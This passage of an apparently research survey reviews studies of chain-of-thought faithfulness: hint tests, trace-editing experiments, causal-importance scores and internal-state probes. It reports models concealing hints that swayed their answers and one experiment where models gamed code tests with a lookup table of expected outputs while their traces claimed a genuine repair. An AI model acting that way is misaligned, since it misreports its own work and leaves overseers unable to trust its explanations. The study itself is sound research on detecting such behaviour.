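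The strongest practical argument against grading only formal proofs used to be that models could write so few of them, but it is now much weaker wherever experts can state the problem in Lean. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems in prose, while the best formal model they considered proved under 19% of the full benchmark in Lean. By the end of October 2026, however, four entrants had proved every theorem in Vals AI's test.

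## Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer

A proof checker can confirm that a set of steps supports an answer, but the model may have reached the answer another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case that Lindsey and colleagues found by tracing the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying. Any grader of steps would pass that method because it is valid, even though the model hadn't used it.

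Researchers plant a hint in the question, alter the written steps, or examine the model's internal states to find cases where the steps don't show how the model reached its answer. These methods measure different things, and their results sometimes conflict.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. A judge then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. A trace that gives only other reasons counts as unfaithful.

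Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their written steps never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later tried six kinds of hint. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

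Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open models on 498 questions with more explicit versions of the same six hints. Five of the hints added text to the question, and these changed a model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model had little to do with it. Young also used a second grading method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

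| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

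The choice of grader matters as much as the choice of model. A phrase search counts any trace that mentions what the professor believes, even in passing, whereas Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the phrase search and seventh under Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% under Sonnet, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Acknowledgement rates are therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

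The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before their reply. Overall, a rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the replies, so a user who sees only the reply would miss about two-thirds of these mentions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Hints that work through the steps

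Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can influence the answer without mentioning the hint. Suppose a student hears that a professor favours option B, looks for arguments for B and finds them convincing. If the student reports only the arguments, the report is incomplete, but the arguments still contributed to the choice.

To separate the two routes, they mix questions and traces from the runs with and without the hint. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the traces that the model writes for each. If p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer:

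```
direct effect   = average of [ p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c) ]
indirect effect = average of [ p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c) ]
```

The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change in p when the hint is left out but the old trace is replaced with the one the model wrote when given the hint. Suppose p is 10% at first, 30% with the hint and the old trace, and 60% with the plain question and the new trace. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50, so the hint affects p mostly through the written steps.

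For three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint on every dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the hinted option. The study's weakest point is the model judge that decided which traces mentioned a hint, which had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

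The objection shows that a trace can omit a hint and still be relevant to the answer. But a reader who wanted to know why the model chose B would learn nothing about the professor from such a trace. Barez and colleagues count it as unfaithful because they require a faithful trace to include every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.

### Altering the trace

Another approach is to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models. According to Young, they cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text, and found that the answer depended on the written reasoning far more for some tasks than for others.

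Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more exact account of what such tests should measure. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A, and require a faithful trace to have three properties:

```
sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low
completeness:   I(P; A | C) is close to 0
necessity:      A depends causally on C
```

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the trace. I(P; A | C) is the amount that the prompt would add to what that person already knows about the answer. Necessity means that changing the trace changes the answer, so nobody can establish it by reading alone. (Sufficiency had a different meaning in the scores for entailment trees.)

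A trace can have some of these properties without the others. If a model answers the Rex question from a loose association and then writes the standard proof, the trace is sufficient but not necessary. It is sufficient because a reader would predict "true" from it. A trace can also be incomplete. For example, a prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 might include a false hint that the perimeter is 32. If the steps give 30 but the model answers 32, the trace is incomplete because the hint that explains the answer appears only in the prompt.

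Necessity is hard to measure. In one measure, Jia and colleagues block the model's access to the trace and record how far the probabilities of its answers shift. They tested it on two models with questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the measure should have been higher for Qwen3-8B, but it was lower. A different measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text, ranked the two models as expected. This result is modest support for the second measure, because it comes from only two models and treats acknowledging the hint as the standard of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

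If an experimenter plants a mistake in the written steps and the answer doesn't change, the model may still have been using the steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment. A model that can correct its own mistake this way may also correct a planted one.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

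In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) changes the question slightly and leaves the trace unedited. The method is to treat the trace as a program, use it to predict the answer to the new question, and check whether the model gives that answer.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model should have found that she makes $18, but it wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, so a check of the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. As a program, the trace is:

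```
answer = price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked)
```

The program predicts 205 when the price is $5, but the model answered 450. The program predicts 178 when there are 32 eggs, but the model answered 72. The model evidently wasn't following a fixed procedure that matched its trace.

Hegde ran this test on 847 traces by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. Of the traces that predicted the model's new answer, 60.6% had the right answer to the original question, compared with 20.1% of those that didn't. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the traces with right answers. One reason is that the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so it could describe a sound method and then fail to carry it out the second time. A model that repeats the same mistake on both questions will pass, so a match isn't proof either. Hegde therefore treats the program as a hypothesis about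 the procedure the trace describes and makes no claim about the model's internal computation.

### Training on answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards a right final answer and ignores the steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this makes a model rely more on what it writes. They used two scores:

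- **Causal importance:** they cut the trace off at each point, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability given the full trace. The score is the average difference, so it is near 0 if the model would have given the same answer without the steps.
- **Sufficiency:** they delete the answer from the trace and ask a second model to guess it, once from the trace alone and once with the question as well. The score is the share of cases in which the two guesses agree.

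Qwen2.5-3B was trained separately on 40 tasks, such as geometry, puzzles and manipulating grids of numbers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on an answer before it wrote anything.

The model was then trained again on the same tasks without being allowed to write any steps. It did about 5 percentage points better on average on the tasks where both scores had ended low, and 18 points worse on the rest. So the scores distinguished tasks where the model needed its steps from tasks where it didn't. Rising accuracy was a poor guide to causal importance, since changes in the two were not significantly correlated.

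Changing how a model is trained can make it rely more on its written steps. On eight tasks with very low scores, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, and causal importance rose to about 0.4 instead of falling to about 0.05. Rewarding either property directly also raised both scores without reducing accuracy.

Jia and colleagues changed how models learn, for example by letting only the trace, and not the prompt or the answer, directly shape each update. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing a few visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces described a genuine repair and almost never mentioned the table. After the modified training, they mentioned it much more often, although the models still cheated. Faithfulness can therefore change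 between versions of a model, so a test of one version may not apply to the next.

### Steps that look important

A reader may not be able to tell which steps in a trace affected the answer, even when the trace as a whole did. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by restarting a model 50 times from each point in a trace. A step's importance is how much it changes the share of restarts that end in the original answer.

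In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to look for an error, and the opening sentences of the two steps look equally important. In the first step, it checked whether it had misread the problem, and its chance of reaching the final answer stayed the same. In the second, it checked a point's coordinates and found a wrong sign, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

When Qwen3-1.7B wrote traces with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues asked language models to find these important steps from the text. Untrained models did poorly, so the researchers also trained some for the task. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps the trained models picked were important, compared with only 8–16% in solutions with a right answer, when the models picked the 0.5% of steps they rated highest.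 Random error in the measurements would have limited even a perfect judge to roughly 61% and 72%, respectively. The text of a successful solution apparently gives little indication of which steps made it succeed.

A step can be logically essential even if its measured importance is zero. "Rex is a dog" is needed in the reference proof about Rex, but a competent model would derive it after almost any restart, so writing it down hardly changes the chance of success. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions. Their measure identifies the steps that changed the course of a solution, which need not be the ones the conclusion depends on.

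### When the answer was settled

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can estimate when it settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* makes this estimate for nine open models on seven sets of problems. It uses the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at the end of each step into probabilities for the next word. The researchers count the model as committed once the probability of the correct answer exceeds 30%, and they check whether the written steps have already stated that answer.

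On average, the model's internal commitment and its written reasoning agreed at 61.9% of steps, meaning it had both settled on the answer and stated it, or done neither. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the model went on writing while its internal commitment barely changed. Much of this text had little effect on the result, since replacing it with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the trace off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

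Agreement between the models' commitment to an answer and their text averaged 68% on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles but only 27% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters answered 98.3% of the ProsQA questions correctly, yet the two agreed at only 33% of steps. These figures describe timing and don't show that the steps were false or insincere. A person may also see at once that Rex is not cold-blooded and then write out the proof. Because the measure tracks only the correct answer, it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one.

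Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In Du and colleagues' summary of their view, traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. Some of the newer results fit this. Yu and colleagues found that steps helped most on tasks where the steps' scores were high. Du and colleagues found at least one important step in nearly all solutions to hard competition problems, but none in many solutions to easier problems.

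The timing study's result is compatible with this finding, although the two seem to conflict. Agreement tended to be lower where writing steps improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), but that result depends heavily on ProsQA. A model may need its first ten steps to find the answer and then write thirty more that add nothing. It would then need the trace to reach its answer, but the trace would be a poor record of when the reasoning ended.

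Internal states may also help to identify individual unfaithful traces. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on how these states change as a trace unfolds. For Qwen3, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 75% over five datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A model judge that read only the text averaged 58%, and a test that made the model answer early averaged 61%. But the classifier depends on the quality of the labels on its training traces. It also needs internal states that outsiders usually can't see in leading commercial models.

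### Whether trees do better

The experiments above all used prose traces, so their results may not hold for entailment trees or proof trees. The closest evidence comes from PrOntoQA, whose puzzles have the logical structure of a proof tree, though the models in the timing study answered in prose. Agreement on these puzzles ranged from about 50% for two models with 14 billion parameters to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. A simple logical structure in the problem evidently doesn't guarantee that the model settles on its answer when the written derivation reaches it.

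The order in which a model produces the answer and the tree probably matters more than the format. In EntailmentBank's tasks, the model receives the right answer before it writes anything, so its tree can't be a record of how it found that answer. The same problem arises when a user asks for a proof tree after the model has answered. The model may have got its answer by association and still build a flawless tree for it, which a checker would rightly accept.

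Some systems work in the opposite order and compute the answer from the derivation. ProofWriter's stepwise version looks for the answer among the conclusions it has derived, and Entailer picks the answer with the strongest proof. Young describes another example, by Lyu and colleagues (2023), in which the model translates a question into a symbolic form, such as a Python program, before solving it. For the school supplies problem, the program might be:

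```
rulers  = 18 - 4
pencils = 6 * 12 - 50
pens    = 40 - 15
print(rulers + pencils + pens)
```

The computer prints 61, and changing the 12 to a 10 would change the result. The answer depends on the derivation by design, so no experiment is needed to establish this. However, a model that had already settled on 61 could write the one-line program "print(61)". The answer would still come from the program, but the program wouldn't show how the model found it. Designs like these guarantee the link between the derivation and the answer, but they don't show why the model wrote that derivation. Young also notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

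Trees could make the editing tests more precise, because they list what each step depends on. An experimenter could change "Rex is a mammal" to "Rex is a reptile", let the model finish the tree, and see whether the final answer changes. The model could still silently repair the error by deriving the correct line again from the premises in the prompt. ProofGrid's stability index compares a model's outputs with one another, not with the computation that produced them, so it doesn't show whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

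### Claims about ability and claims about process

Whether the written steps need to show how the model reached its answer depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a model writes a Lean proof of a theorem, a valid proof and a correct formal statement are enough to show that it can prove that theorem. It doesn't matter whether the model searched for the proof, adapted one from its training data or settled on the strategy before writing the first line. Recall would matter if the score were meant to show that the model can prove new theorems, but evaluators can test that with new problems, without knowing whether the written steps reflect how the model found the proof.

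Suppose a model recommends a lower dose of a drug and cites the patient's kidney function. A doctor can check whether the argument is medically sound, but a sound argument doesn't show that the model chose the dose because of the kidney function. The model might have responded to the patient's age, or to a remark in the notes about what another doctor preferred. To test whether it did, someone would have to change the kidney results or the remark and see whether the recommendation changes.

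Researchers often make claims of this second kind without such tests. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, the central claims depended on the trace showing how the model actually reasoned. Nwadike and colleagues propose both validity and faithfulness as main targets for evaluation. The two need separate scores because a model could always write valid derivations without basing any of its answers on them.
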